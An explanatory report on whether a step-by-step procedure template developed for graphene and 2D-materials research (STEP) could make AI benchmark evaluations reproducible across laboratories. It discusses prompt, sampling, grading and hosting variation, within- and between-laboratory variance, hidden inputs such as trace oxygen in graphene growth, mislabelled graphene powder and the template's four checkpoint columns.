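# Whether a standard procedure template would make AI evaluation results reproducible across laboratories

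## What an AI evaluation is and what it means to reproduce one

An AI evaluation is a test of an AI model that yields a score, or a finding about what the model can do or how it behaves. Most evaluations use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks (items) with a rule for scoring them. Two groups can run the same benchmark on the same model and report different scores, and their write-ups often omit the details that would explain the difference. *Closing the reproducibility gap* (Bøggild, Booth and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same problem in experimental physics, in research on graphene and other crystals one or a few atoms thick. It proposes a Standardised Template for Experimental Procedures (STEP), a table that records an experiment step by step so that another laboratory can repeat it. It is not yet known whether a similar template would make AI evaluation results reproducible.

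Developers, the companies that train AI models, test them for dangerous abilities and cite the scores when they argue that a model is safe enough to release. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, point out that developers' reports often omit basic details of method. One of their examples is ProtocolQA, a published multiple-choice benchmark that OpenAI turned into an open-ended test for its report on the o3 model. The change may well have made the test harder and more realistic, as OpenAI intended, but an outsider who runs the published version of ProtocolQA is not running the test that OpenAI ran.

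Governments have begun to rely on such scores too. A US executive order of June 2026 sets up a classified benchmark for the hacking abilities of AI models. Developers whose models pass the threshold are asked to give the government access for up to 30 days before the first outside partners get it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one official, the director of the National Security Agency, both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside validation. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August. No template can help an outsider rerun a classified test. By contrast, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility,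 as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes. But the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) says that consistent practices for reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

### One evaluation from start to finish

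GPQA-Diamond is a convenient example because it is simple. It consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, each with four possible answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, follows it through every stage in *Why benchmarking is hard*.

The tester first chooses an exact version of a model, since developers sometimes update a model without changing its name. The tester can run it on the developer's servers or, if the developer has released the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), on another company's servers or the tester's own machines. The same model can perform differently depending on who hosts it, because some hosts store the weights at lower precision to save memory and some cut off long answers.

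Every tester uses the same questions, but the rest of the prompt varies. Epoch AI compared four popular programs for running GPQA-Diamond. One tells the model to think step by step, another also tells it to give the answer in a set form on the last line, a third asks only for the set form, and the fourth asks only for a letter at the end. Some also put a standing instruction, called a system message, before the question.

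An evaluation also depends on sampling settings. A language model produces text one fragment at a time by assigning a probability to every possible next fragment, and software then draws one. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely fragment, and higher temperatures give unlikely fragments more of a chance. A random seed, where the host allows one, fixes the sequence of draws. The four programs have default temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Output can vary even at zero, because hosts process requests in batches and the batching can change the output. Many newer models also have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much working the model writes out before it answers.

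For GPQA-Diamond, little remains to be done except marking. Many current evaluations, however, test models that act over many steps. For those, the tester must attach a scaffold, which is a program around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software-repair problems, the scaffold lets the model open files, edit code and run commands, and feeds the results back to it. The model works in an environment, typically a container, which is a sealed-off space on a computer with its own software and share of memory. These environments can fail. Because of infrastructure trouble, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic, another developer, describes a less visible fault on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. If a container's guaranteed memory equals its hard limit, a brief spike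 in memory use kills a run that would otherwise have succeeded, and the failure counts against the model.

A grader then marks each answer. For GPQA-Diamond, the grader is usually a short piece of code that searches the text for a letter, and it can miss a correct answer in an unexpected format. Coding benchmarks run the model's code against a set of tests. For open-ended questions, the grader is often a second language model with a marking scheme.

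Last, the tester combines the marks into one number. Epoch AI reports that testers usually run a benchmark like GPQA-Diamond 8 to 32 times and average the results. Other rules measure different things. Pass@k, for example, counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves every task half the time and its attempts are independent, its average score is 50%, but its pass@4 score is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. The tester must also decide how to handle crashed requests. Epoch AI counted errors as wrong answers when it was comparing hosts, but for its public results it normally reruns until the errors are gone.

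People who read a reported score seldom learn all of this. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 5,079 reported results on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, from eight organisations. Of these, 4,975 (98%) lacked at least one field from a minimal list of the information needed to rerun the evaluation. That figure includes results missing only one field, and it measures incomplete reporting, not how much scores would change in a rerun. *Evaluation Cards* also flagged 11 cases in which the same model's score differed notably between setups.

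### Repeatability, reproducibility and replicability

Reproducing such a score can mean several things. Bøggild and colleagues distinguish three, by who does the work and what stays the same. Repeatability means that the same person gets the same result under exactly the same conditions. Reproducibility means that a different person gets it with the same protocol, materials and type of equipment, which tests whether the written method is clear and transferable. Replicability means that a different person reaches the same finding with a different protocol, different materials or different equipment, which shows that the underlying principle holds more widely. Other fields swap the last two terms. According to SciSure's *How To Improve Experimental Reproducibility Across Multiple Labs*, the US National Academies reserve "reproducibility" for getting consistent results from the same data and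 code.

The definitions carry over to AI fairly well. A tester who reruns an unchanged script on an unchanged model is checking repeatability. A second group that runs the same script on similar machines, with the same model version and settings, is checking reproducibility. A group that writes its own prompt and grader is attempting a replication, even if it uses the same questions and reports the score under the same benchmark name. Much of what looks like failed reproduction in AI is failed replication, because testers tend to rebuild a benchmark in their own software instead of running the original code.

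Such replications can succeed. Epoch AI compared its own GPQA-Diamond scores for a selection of top models with those reported by the developers and found no significant difference for any model. This suggests that benchmark scores need not depend heavily on who runs the test. However, the comparison covers only one short, simple benchmark, and with just 198 questions, a significance test could easily miss a true difference of a few points.

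### Spread within a laboratory and spread between laboratories

Even a faithful rerun rarely gives the identical number. ISO's *Precision of test methods* (1986), an international standard on comparing laboratories, starts from the observation that tests on presumably identical material in presumably identical circumstances do not generally yield identical results, since nobody can control every factor. The remedy in measurement science is an interlaboratory comparison. Several laboratories measure the same samples, each the same number of times, and a statistician splits the spread of the results in two:

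s_R² = s_r² + s_L²

Here s_r is the repeatability standard deviation, the typical scatter of one laboratory's repeated results. The between-laboratory standard deviation, s_L, describes how far the laboratories' long-run averages lie from one another. The reproducibility standard deviation, s_R, is the scatter to expect among single results from different laboratories. Its square is the sum of the squares of s_r and s_L because the two kinds of error are independent.

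The split matters because averaging more runs reduces only the within-laboratory variance. Suppose three laboratories test one model on one benchmark, and their average scores over many runs would settle at 67%, 70% and 73% because of unrecorded differences in prompt and grader. The variance of those averages is 9, so s_L is 3 points. Suppose also that single runs within any one laboratory have a standard deviation of 4 points, a variance of 16. Then s_R² is 16 + 9 = 25, and single results from different laboratories have a standard deviation of 5 points. If each laboratory averages n runs, the within-laboratory variance falls to 16/n while the between-laboratory variance stays at 9.

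| Runs averaged by each laboratory | Variance within a laboratory | Variance between laboratories | Total | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 9 | 25 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 9 | 13 | 3.6 |
| 16 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 9 | 9.16 | 3.0 |

After 16 runs, the lowest laboratory reports 67% and the highest reports 73%, each with a standard error of 1 point. Both results look precise, but they disagree. More runs would reduce the standard errors without resolving the disagreement.

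Both kinds of spread occur in real evaluations. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran one unchanged setup 23 times on LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tasks in which a model must use outside tools. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The average of all 23 has a standard error of about 1.1 points. Part of the spread came from the grader, a language model that wrote new marking criteria for every run. A protocol that prescribes a more consistent grader can therefore also reduce the spread within a laboratory.

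Results can differ between laboratories for reasons other than random sampling. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) compared official results from HELM, a public collection of benchmark runs, with local reruns, answer by answer. On one benchmark, the official and local runs followed the same recipe but drew different items, so their answers could not be compared. On another, the official records for the Pythia family of models contained empty answers, all scored zero, while the local run produced real answers with low but non-zero scores. Repeating either run would not have removed these differences. On a third benchmark, agreement was about 92%, which is roughly what random sampling would produce.

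The formula comes with conditions that AI evaluations do not always meet. ISO intends its basic method for procedures that are already standardised and in regular use in a number of laboratories, and assumes roughly normal (bell-shaped) results. An empty-answer fault does not produce a bell curve, because it changes only one laboratory's score, and by a large amount. The choice of questions also adds variation. NIST has published a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of individual questions and breaks down the variance in scores, and has tested it on 22 models and three benchmarks. The choice of questions cannot cause differences between laboratories that use the same ones, but it does limit what their scores imply about questions outside the benchmark.

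### Three things a template might do

If the trouble lies mostly in s_L, a template could help in more than one way. The most modest is to have testers record what they did. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to keep the model version, the host, the exact code version, the prompt templates, the settings, and complete logs of both the model and the grader. Recording these doesn't change the scores, so two laboratories with different prompts will still disagree, but a reader can see why, and a third laboratory can choose one of the setups and run it. McCaslin and colleagues concede that even a highly detailed report may not permit replication when the model, the scaffold or the test itself is private.

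A template could instead require every laboratory to use the same prompt, grader and budget. This is a direct way to reduce s_L, but if the common prompt suits a model badly, every laboratory will agree on a score that is too low. Under the network's guidance, scoring should therefore always be the same across the models being compared, but prompts and settings may need to fit the model when the aim is to find out the most it can do. Agreement also doesn't prove that a score is correct, since laboratories that share a faulty grader will reproduce one another's mistakes.

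Skill is the hardest part of a method to pass on. *Research on scalable graphene faces a reproducibility gap* (Bøggild, 2023) describes a 2016 paper from Bøggild's group on assembling stacks of atom-thin crystals. The group reported every sample from the best to the worst, repeated the study with new samples when a reviewer asked, and included all the details it thought might help. Researchers still wrote in because they could not get the method to work, and two postdocs ran an informal helpdesk for several years. Bøggild now thinks the group should have asked independent teams to try the method before publication.

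AI testing also relies on know-how of this kind. An experienced tester recognises that a string of empty answers points to a fault at the host rather than the model's inability to answer, and reads transcripts, the full records of what a model was shown, wrote and did, to find out why a run failed. Epoch AI describes trying one host after another until one reproduces a known score, which it calls laborious and costly. A template field might pass some of that experience to the next laboratory, or very little of it.

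Recording, standardising and teaching can succeed or fail separately, so each needs its own test. For example, a trial in which authors fill in more fields because of a new checklist is good evidence that the checklist improves recording, but not that their scores would agree.

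## Why results on graphene and other 2D materials fail to reproduce

Graphene is a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Since physicists isolated it in 2004, researchers have made many similarly thin crystals, known as 2D materials, which could serve as components in electronic devices. Bøggild and colleagues argue that unreliable results keep much of this research from being put to use. The percentages they cite are for science in general. In a 2016 poll by the journal Nature, 70% of 1,576 scientists said they had failed to reproduce someone else's experiment, and physicists and chemists did better than average. The evidence on 2D materials is mostly individual failures, and researchers have traced the causes of several.

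### A material that is all surface

Most atoms in an ordinary solid lie inside it, where air cannot reach them, but every atom in graphene is exposed (Peplow, 2026, *These Graphene Experts Are Trying to Close the Reproducibility Gap*). Small differences in temperature, humidity or vibration can decide whether a procedure works, and papers do not always record them. The time between steps can matter too, because a sheet left in air over a weekend may pick up more contamination than one processed immediately, even if the written procedure is the same for both.

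Researchers commonly make graphene in two ways. The older method is to peel layers off a lump of graphite with sticky tape, which gives clean flakes only a few tens of micrometres across. Chemical vapour deposition (CVD) produces larger sheets. Researchers pass a carbon-containing gas such as methane over copper at about 1,000 °C. The methane breaks apart, and its carbon atoms form a honeycomb pattern on the copper (Neff 2024, *Graphene Gets Cleaned Up*).

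The sheet is then stuck to a piece of copper, and someone has to move it to where it will be used. This transfer can wrinkle or contaminate the film, which is just 0.3 nanometres thick. Bøggild counts nearly 3,000 articles on transferring 2D materials. Many claim to have at least partly solved the problem, but researchers are still working on it.

### Oxygen in the reactor

A recipe for CVD graphene gives the temperature, growth time and pressure of each gas, but laboratories have still struggled to get consistent films. Amontree, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducible graphene synthesis by oxygen-free chemical vapour deposition*, identify trace oxygen as the main hidden input in low-pressure growth. A hidden input is anything that changes a result but is not reported with it.

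The group built a reactor that keeps oxygen out. Research-grade gases commonly contain oxygen in the parts-per-million range, so they fitted purifiers that reduce impurities to below 100 parts per trillion. They also checked the metal fittings for leaks and added an entry chamber so they could change samples without letting air into the reactor. Then they added oxygen in measured amounts.

In one experiment, researchers grew graphene at 1,000 °C without the hydrogen that most recipes include. With no oxygen, separate grains appeared within 10 seconds and merged into a continuous film by 120 seconds. With oxygen at 0.1 microtorr, roughly a ten-billionth of atmospheric pressure, the grains started to grow but then shrank and disappeared.

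As expected, hydrogen offset some of this damage by raising the amount of oxygen needed to destroy the film, but oxygen still had a large effect. In a typical hydrogen-rich mixture, a film grown without oxygen was complete in 12 minutes. One microtorr of oxygen slowed growth about fivefold, and at 4 or 8 microtorr the film never closed. In ASME's *Minute Contamination Can Wreck Graphene Production*, James Hone, one of the senior researchers, explains that oxygen eats away at the edges of growing grains, so they never quite join and pinholes remain.

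Oxygen also worsened the films that did close. Amontree and colleagues grew four samples for 120 minutes each with different amounts of oxygen. More oxygen led to more defects and lower conductivity. It also left disordered carbon on the surface, which raised the ratio of carbon with the wrong type of bond to carbon with graphene's type from 3.0% without oxygen to 15.4% at 1.32 microtorr.

To test repeatability, the group ran one oxygen-free recipe 12 times, then eight more times nine months later. Grain density and size had a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 13%. A second reactor of a different design, at another site, gave closely matching results. Both reactors worked at low pressure and heated the whole chamber, so it is unclear whether the finding applies to growth at atmospheric pressure or in cold-wall reactors.

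Without oxygen, the growth rate also followed a simple rule whenever there was much more hydrogen than methane:

growth rate ∝ P(CH₄) / √P(H₂)

P is the partial pressure of a gas, its share of the total pressure. At a fixed temperature, doubling the methane doubles the growth rate, and quadrupling the hydrogen halves it. A researcher can therefore use the pressures in a written recipe to predict how changing them will affect the growth rate. But an unmeasured microtorr of oxygen in the reactor can make that prediction wrong by a factor of about five.

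A template field for oxygen would have been hard to fill in. The gas enters through leaks, from the supply cylinders and from molecules clinging to surfaces, and the amount varies over time. Amontree and colleagues also found that copper accumulating on the reactor's quartz tube changed how sensitive the process was to oxygen, so two runs of the same recipe could differ because one tube had been used more.

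About ten years earlier, members of the same Montreal team had already shown that traces of oxygen can slow growth and etch graphene away. Showing how much reproducibility improves without oxygen required a purpose-built reactor. Nobody can now measure how much oxygen was present in earlier experiments, so it is hard to say how much of the scatter in their results it explains.

### Mislabelled powder

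Many users buy graphene as a powder of small flakes instead of growing it. A flake of a few layers keeps many of graphene's unusual properties, but thicker flakes behave more like graphite, the material in pencil leads. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets the limit at fewer than 10 layers.

In 2018 Alan Kauling and colleagues at the National University of Singapore published a survey of powders sold as graphene by about 60 suppliers in America, Asia and Europe. Two news articles agree that the powders were mostly not graphene, but they give different figures. Physics World's *The value of sorting graphene flakes from fakes* reports that most samples contained less than 10% graphene by the ISO definition, and only one contained more than 40%. Gizmodo's *Most Commercial Graphene Is Just Expensive Pencil Lead* reports that samples from only a third of the companies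 contained less than 10%, and that no sample reached 50%.

A difference of this size can ruin a replication even if both laboratories follow the protocol exactly. Suppose each mixes one gram of "graphene" into a plastic. If one powder is 40% graphene and the other 10%, the first plastic contains four times as much graphene as the second, even though the written amounts are identical.

Impurities cause similar problems. The American Ceramic Society's *Poor quality or fake graphene could be hindering your research* describes another study from 2018, in which Esrafilzadeh and Jalili found silicon in many commercial samples, although production should have removed it. Contaminated graphene performed up to 50% worse as an electrode than pure graphene. The researchers believe this contamination explains many of the inconsistent reports on graphene's properties, but the electrode tests show only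 that silicon can cause a large difference, not how often it did so in other people's experiments.

Chemistry World's *An independent view on the graphene war* accepts that some companies pass off graphite as graphene, but objects to treating all lower-grade material as fake. This is a fair defence of the industry, but reproducibility depends on whether the buyer knows what the powder contains, and accurately labelled thick flakes cause no confusion. The survey also covered only flakes, so its results don't apply to the films that laboratories grow themselves.

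When a methods section identifies graphene only by its supplier, readers have to rely on the supplier's label. *Benchmarking of graphene-based materials* tested commercial products against their producers' descriptions and, unlike earlier work, published the producers' names. The Singapore group also developed a testing procedure. In *Researchers offer solution in fight against fake graphene* (2018), its leader, Antonio Castro Neto, says he hopes the results will speed up work on an ISO standard. With a common test, a laboratory could report the powder's measured properties along with the name of the product it ordered.

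### The best device out of dozens

Researchers who build transistors from 2D materials sometimes report only the best one, known in the field as the "hero device", which may have come after dozens of failures. Peplow quotes Amaia Zurutuza, scientific director of the graphene manufacturer Graphenea, on what happens when companies try to repeat such work: "So many times we find that it's not as good as it seems".

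A hero device can still be good evidence that something is possible. Amontree and colleagues used a single device to show the fractional quantum Hall effect, a delicate electrical effect that appears only in very clean samples. For room-temperature conductivity, where typical performance matters more, they reported the average and range of three devices and made an array of 50 others to check the material's uniformity.

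Reproduction problems start when readers mistake the best device for a typical one. Suppose a group makes 25 devices by the same process and publishes only the best. Another laboratory learns the process perfectly and makes one device. Its chance of beating the published device is 1 in 26, because each of the 26 devices is equally likely to be the best. The second laboratory will probably get a worse result and may well think it made a mistake.

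Zurutuza adds that her company often cannot tell whether it followed exactly the same procedure, because the published information is incomplete. A disappointing result could then mean that the company missed a step, or that it followed every step and got an average device.

Failed replications also tend to go unpublished. Bøggild's laboratory has often been unable to make published transfer methods work, even when it followed them exactly. It would then alter the method until it worked, and could publish the altered version as a new method. An article about the failed attempt would have been much harder to publish. There may be so many transfer methods partly because the existing ones reproduce poorly.

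Independent testing can settle such doubts. Bøggild once reviewed a manuscript from a highly regarded group in Beijing and worried that its excellent results came from the group's skill rather than the method. The group replied with documentation that an independent group had already reproduced the work. Bøggild was struck by how seldom papers include such evidence.

### Different readings from the same sample

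Two laboratories can also disagree because they measure differently. Raman spectroscopy, a routine test for graphene, records how the colour of laser light shifts when the sample scatters it, which gives information about the number of layers and the defects. In an international comparison of the technique, published by Piers Turner and colleagues in 2022, seventeen laboratories received small samples from the same CVD wafer. Peplow reports that their results differed widely depending on the instrument, the measurement protocol and the conditions in the laboratory. Changes to the procedure cut the uncertainty by up to a factor of 15, so for the quantity that improved most, nearly all of the disagreement came from the measurement rather than the graphene.

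A later paper, *A large interlaboratory electron diffraction study of monolayer graphene* (Tillotson, Thornley and Talbott, 2026), shows in detail how such disagreements arise. It tested how reliably laboratories can recognise a single layer. The operator sends a beam of electrons through the sheet to produce rings of bright spots, then divides the brightness of the second ring by that of the first. By convention, a ratio of 1 or less means one layer. A known two-layer sample gave about 2.5.

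The organisers first tried a draft protocol on three people at the University of Manchester. One of them averaged the spots differently from the other two, which made the error bars smaller. Even after the organisers reprocessed the data, this person's ratios implied that the sheet was more than one layer thick everywhere, which other tests contradicted. All three samples came back with visible damage from poor handling. A fourth participant could not submit results because a 200-kilovolt beam had damaged the graphene.

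The organisers then rewrote the protocol. They stressed careful handling, fixed the beam at 80 kilovolts, doubled the minimum number of patterns from 10 to 20 and supplied a spreadsheet that did the averaging. Sixteen laboratories on several continents received new samples, and the organisers excluded the data from one. Across the 378 patterns from the other 15, the average ratio was 0.93, with a typical deviation of 0.20. If the readings followed a bell curve, more than a third would lie above 1, and the conventional rule would count those areas as thicker than one layer, even though the sheets were about 97% single-layer.

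The revised protocol still allowed serious differences between laboratories. One laboratory's sample carried particles containing silicon, gold, calcium and chlorine. A contaminated furnace might explain them, but the organisers never established the source. Another laboratory used an aperture twice as wide as anyone else's, so its beam often covered two crystals. The organisers added limits on aperture size and beam intensity, and the resulting method went into an ISO technical specification. Tillotson and colleagues conclude that a laboratory that follows this method can be highly confident that a ratio below 1.2 indicates a single layer.

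The laboratory whose data the organisers left out had looked like the best of the 16, with an average ratio of 0.99 and a typical uncertainty of only 0.04. A badly calibrated detector had probably added a large, even background to every spot. A large enough background pushes the ratio towards 1 whatever the sample. For example, true brightnesses of 70 and 100 give a ratio of 0.70, but adding a background of 1,000 to both changes it to 1,070/1,100, or 0.97. The organisers found the fault by looking at the raw patterns, and they added a minimum signal-to-background ratio to the protocol.

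### Unrecorded, unknown and withheld

A template such as STEP would help most with failures that occur because researchers know a detail but leave it out. The aperture size, the averaging method and the hours between two steps each take a line to write down, and researchers will often include them when prompted. Manual skill is harder to write down. After a team at MIT discovered superconductivity in twisted double layers of graphene, many groups struggled to make good enough samples. In 2024 the team ran a workshop to teach the method in person, which Bøggild and colleagues call highly successful.

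No one can record an input they do not know about. A grower with a small leak or a buyer with a mislabelled powder could fill in every field honestly and still omit the input that mattered. Bøggild and colleagues recommend logging secondary conditions such as humidity and vibration automatically, because a pattern in the log may later reveal a cause. But a humidity log would not have revealed a microtorr of oxygen inside a sealed reactor. Recording what each step should produce also helps, because if a film should close in 12 minutes and does not, the second laboratory at least knows where to start looking.

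Once someone has found a hidden input, it can be added to a template, as background signal was added to the diffraction protocol. So a template needs revision as researchers learn more. AI testers face a similar limit when they run a model on someone else's servers. They can record the host's name, but may be unable to see how it batches requests or at what precision it stores the weights.

When authors withhold results, they usually know what is missing. A template could ask how many devices they made and how many worked, which would show how typical a hero device is, but they may not want to answer. Bøggild and colleagues note that early-career researchers sometimes feel it is risky to share hard-won know-how, and that people in such a competitive field can get ahead by holding others back. Journals and funders could make the count compulsory, though outsiders would still find it hard to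 check. Even so, authors who now say nothing about failures would have to report them, leave a visible blank or write down a false number.

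## The STEP template and what it records

Peter Bøggild, who studies 2D materials at the Technical University of Denmark, drafted the STEP proposal and posted it with 13 co-authors as a preprint in September 2024. *Protocols and tools to enable reproducibility in 2D materials research* (Bøggild, Booth and colleagues, 2025), a revised version, appeared in the December issue of Nature Reviews Physics. Two of the original authors had left and one new author had joined. The first preprint included one fully worked example, the assembly of a stack of 2D crystals. The preprint's current abstract lists two more, for growing graphene on copper foil and for transferring it by a wet method.

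The authors at first expected STEP to apply immediately to other natural sciences and to technology. In the published version, which the American Ceramic Society quotes, they expect the template to need some modification outside physics and materials science. It would presumably need modification for AI testing too.

Before STEP, *CVD Process Design for 2-D Material Synthesis* (2023) had proposed a reporting guideline for chemical vapour deposition, on the grounds that papers described the process only in part and the reactor not at all. *Are we facing a reproducibility crises in materials synthesis?* (Correa, Silva and colleagues, 2026) later checked what was reported in 475 papers on growing molybdenum disulphide, a 2D semiconductor, by heating powders in a tube furnace. All the papers dated from before STEP could have had much influence. About 80% gave the temperature, but only about half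 gave the masses of the powders. The dimensions of the tube appeared in 27%, and those of the small boats that hold the powders in 2%. Researchers were much more likely to report their settings than the shape of their equipment, although the shape affects how the gas flows.

### The four checkpoints

Researchers fill in STEP by breaking their procedure into tasks and subtasks and giving each one a row. Every row has four columns, called checkpoints.

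The materials and equipment column covers makers, models, modifications and acceptable substitutes. For example, someone who peels graphene off graphite would give the brand and grade of the sticky tape and the properties of the graphite. Substitutes are worth listing because other laboratories seldom own exactly the same equipment, and an ordinary parts list doesn't show which parts they can safely swap.

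Under parameters and ranges, researchers record the conditions they controlled, such as temperature, pressure and gas flow, and those they did not, such as room humidity. For each critical setting, they add the range of values they tried. Unlike a single value, which shows only what worked once, a range can show how far a setting can drift before the step fails, provided the researchers say which values failed.

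The column for issues, warnings, troubleshooting and difficulties is for advice that colleagues usually pass on to each other. One of the authors' examples is a warning that growing a certain tellurium compound at high temperature can produce a toxic oxide. Another is to change the spin speed or the thickness of the liquid if a film spread by spinning comes out uneven.

The last item, validation and expected outcome, describes what a researcher should see if the step has worked. After a researcher adds nitrogen to graphene, for example, an X-ray measurement should show a peak near 400 electronvolts. A second laboratory can then tell which step went wrong.

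Authors fill in these columns where they consider it possible and relevant. If they leave one blank, a reader cannot tell whether nothing about the step matters or nobody thought about it.

Even a completed field can be useless. Correa and colleagues also reviewed papers on making gold nanoparticles in boiling water, some of which reported temperatures between 200 and 500 °C. The researchers who reported these temperatures had copied them from the hotplate's display, but the solution could get no hotter than its boiling point. They would have entered the same wrong numbers in a field labelled "temperature" unless it came with instructions on where to measure.

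### Sealing graphene between two flakes

Bjarke Sørensen Jessen wrote the first worked example with input from Bøggild. It describes how to seal a single layer of graphene between two flakes of hexagonal boron nitride, an insulating crystal. The researcher peels both crystals into thin layers with tape, presses them onto chips of oxidised silicon and searches the chips under a microscope for good flakes. The researcher then picks up a boron nitride flake with a soft polymer stamp, uses the flake to lift the graphene, and sets both down on a second boron nitride flake. The table below condenses five of the rows covering the steps before the stamp is used.

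| Task | Materials and equipment | Parameters and ranges | Issues, warnings, troubleshooting and difficulties | Validation and expected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the chip in oxygen plasma for 30 seconds at 20–50 watts | Named plasma machine; chip with 90 or 285 nm of oxide | Best settings vary by machine; optimise locally | Remove hydrocarbons without roughening the surface; move on within seconds | (blank) |
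| Press the tape onto the chip | Blunt object, such as a pencil or gloved finger | Less than 10 seconds after opening the chamber | Needs a little practice; rub just hard enough to squeeze out air | Check later, under the microscope |
| Heat the chip | Any hotplate accurate to 5 °C | 100 °C for 1 minute; 2 minutes is fine, less than 1 is not | (blank) | (blank) |
| Remove the tape | Two pairs of tweezers | Angle, speed and force make no important difference | If there is little graphene, try more plasma time or power | Tape residue around the flakes, not on top of them |
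| Find graphene flakes | Microscope with 10x and 100x lenses | White light | Judging thickness takes practice; software can help | 5–10 single-layer flakes of at least 100 µm² per square centimetre |

Several of these entries make sense only together. The plasma, an electrically charged gas, removes hydrocarbons from the chip, but the chip starts to collect them again from the air as soon as the chamber opens. That is why the next row sets a 10-second limit and why Jessen and Bøggild recommend treating only one or two chips at a time. A conventional methods section would probably omit the limit.

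The heating step also depends on an earlier choice, the type of tape. At 100 °C, the recommended Scotch tape softens enough for the flakes to settle against the chip but does not melt. Jessen and Bøggild say that the type of tape is not critical in itself, but that another tape may need another temperature. Their note is there because a laboratory that used its own tape at 100 °C could get a poor result even while following each row of the template.

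A second laboratory can compare its flake count with the expected number before starting hours of assembly. The check is rough, since Jessen and Bøggild warn that the number varies considerably from chip to chip and with practice. If the true average were five flakes per chip and the flakes landed independently, about one chip in eight would have two or fewer, so a single poor chip is weak evidence of a mistake. Three poor chips in a row would occur by chance only about once in 500 tries, which would give the laboratory good reason to look for a fault. The count would not show whether the fault lay in the plasma, the delay, the heating or the graphite.

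### Settings that do not matter

The row on removing the tape includes information that a plain list of settings would leave out. Jessen and Bøggild have seen no important difference from changing the angle or speed of the tweezers, which a careful researcher new to the procedure might otherwise spend days testing. They add that the chip will probably have tape residue in many places, but that this should not matter as long as the flakes are clean.

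Later rows contain similar remarks. The researcher heats the chip to 110 °C before the stamp touches the first flake, but the authors note that the exact temperature is unimportant and that much lower temperatures can have advantages. A list of settings would present "110 °C" and "10 seconds" as equally important, so a second laboratory with limited time would not know which to control tightly. Readers of a complete configuration file for an AI evaluation have the same problem.

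Some rows record disagreement between laboratories. Some groups recommend a different tape for boron nitride, but Jessen and Bøggild have not found this necessary. After the stamp has picked up the graphene, groups use very different methods to pull it away from the chip, with seemingly similar results. Jessen and Bøggild suggest taking one to five minutes.

Other entries are precautions whose value nobody has established. At the end, the researcher dissolves the polymer by dipping the chip in chloroform, acetone and isopropanol for about 10 seconds each, and repeats the cycle until the chip is clean. One long bath in chloroform would be simpler, but the authors have seen it contaminate and degrade some 2D materials. They don't know whether it harms this stack. A reader who has to change the cleaning step therefore knows why the dips are short and how strong the evidence for this is.

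All these judgements rest on the experience of one group and its contacts. Jessen and Bøggild do not report an experiment that varied the tweezers' angle and counted flakes. A setting that makes no difference on their equipment could matter elsewhere, so "does not matter" is best read as advice to check that setting last.

### Where the written procedure stops

Jessen and Bøggild's example protocol leaves out a good deal, although they call it the most comprehensive in the literature for this process. It starts with the polymer stamp already made and refers to another paper for how to make one.

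The plasma settings are only a starting point. Machines differ, so the paper tells readers to optimise time, power and pressure on their own system. A laboratory that copies the 30-second treatment exactly may get a worse result than one that changes it. The aim is the same on any machine, a surface that is clean but not rough, and too little graphene on the chip suggests too little plasma. Each laboratory must still find the right settings by experiment.

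Practice is harder to supply in writing. The advice to be fast but calm when pressing on the tape is sensible, but it won't teach anyone how hard to rub. Recognising a single layer of graphene by its faint contrast under the microscope also takes practice, although the paper mentions software that can do it automatically.

The largest omission is the stacking machine, which holds the stamp above the chip and lowers it onto the flake. Jessen and Bøggild say it is beyond the recipe's scope and list requirements for it instead. The heater should reach 200 °C and hold its temperature to within 0.1 °C, the machine should be somewhere free of vibration, and the lens must leave room for the glass slide that carries the stamp. They also recommend a motor for the vertical movement, so that results depend less on the operator. With a motor, a recipe can specify a speed that others can set, instead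 of an instruction to approach slowly.

Some researchers want to automate much more of the process. *Advances and opportunities for automated robotic preparation of 2D materials* (2026) reports that people still do the vast majority of assembly by hand, from peeling the crystals to stacking them, and proposes robots partly to address poor reproducibility. Laboratories using robots would still need a written procedure, but a template could record more of the operator's skill as settings.

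The example also falls short of the paper's instructions in places. The paper lists room humidity and temperature as typical uncontrolled parameters to record, yet the recipe for assembly in ordinary air states neither. In the preprint, one step of the final pick-up has the researcher bring the stamp into contact with the graphene flake, when it should be the second boron nitride flake. This looks like a leftover from the previous pick-up. An expert would probably correct it without noticing, but a beginner could spend an afternoon on the mistake. An outsider who tried the recipe before publication would have had a good chance of finding it.

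### Five hours for two people

Jessen and Bøggild needed about five hours to write down and format the example, or ten person-hours for a process they already knew well. A paper on a new device may combine several such procedures, and five would take 50 person-hours at the same rate. A group could reuse its sheets in later papers, though, and record only the changes.

The authors accept that this adds to the work of publishing, but say it will save laboratories trying to repeat the experiment far more time than the writers spend. They also expect that a doctoral student about to spend a year on a replication would be unlikely to ignore a STEP sheet. This seems plausible, since a single reader who saves more than ten hours would make up for the time spent on the worked example, and Bøggild's group had previously answered questions about one of its methods for years. But the only figure the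 authors give in support is the five hours of writers' time, and they have not measured how much time readers save.

The effort a group puts into writing a good sheet also mainly saves time for other groups, including its competitors. The authors therefore do not rely on goodwill alone. They suggest that journals could make STEP part of their formal review criteria, or that individual reviewers could ask for it. They also see doctoral theses as a natural place for the sheets, because theses have room for detail that journal articles leave out. They hope that digital laboratory notebooks will eventually include the template.

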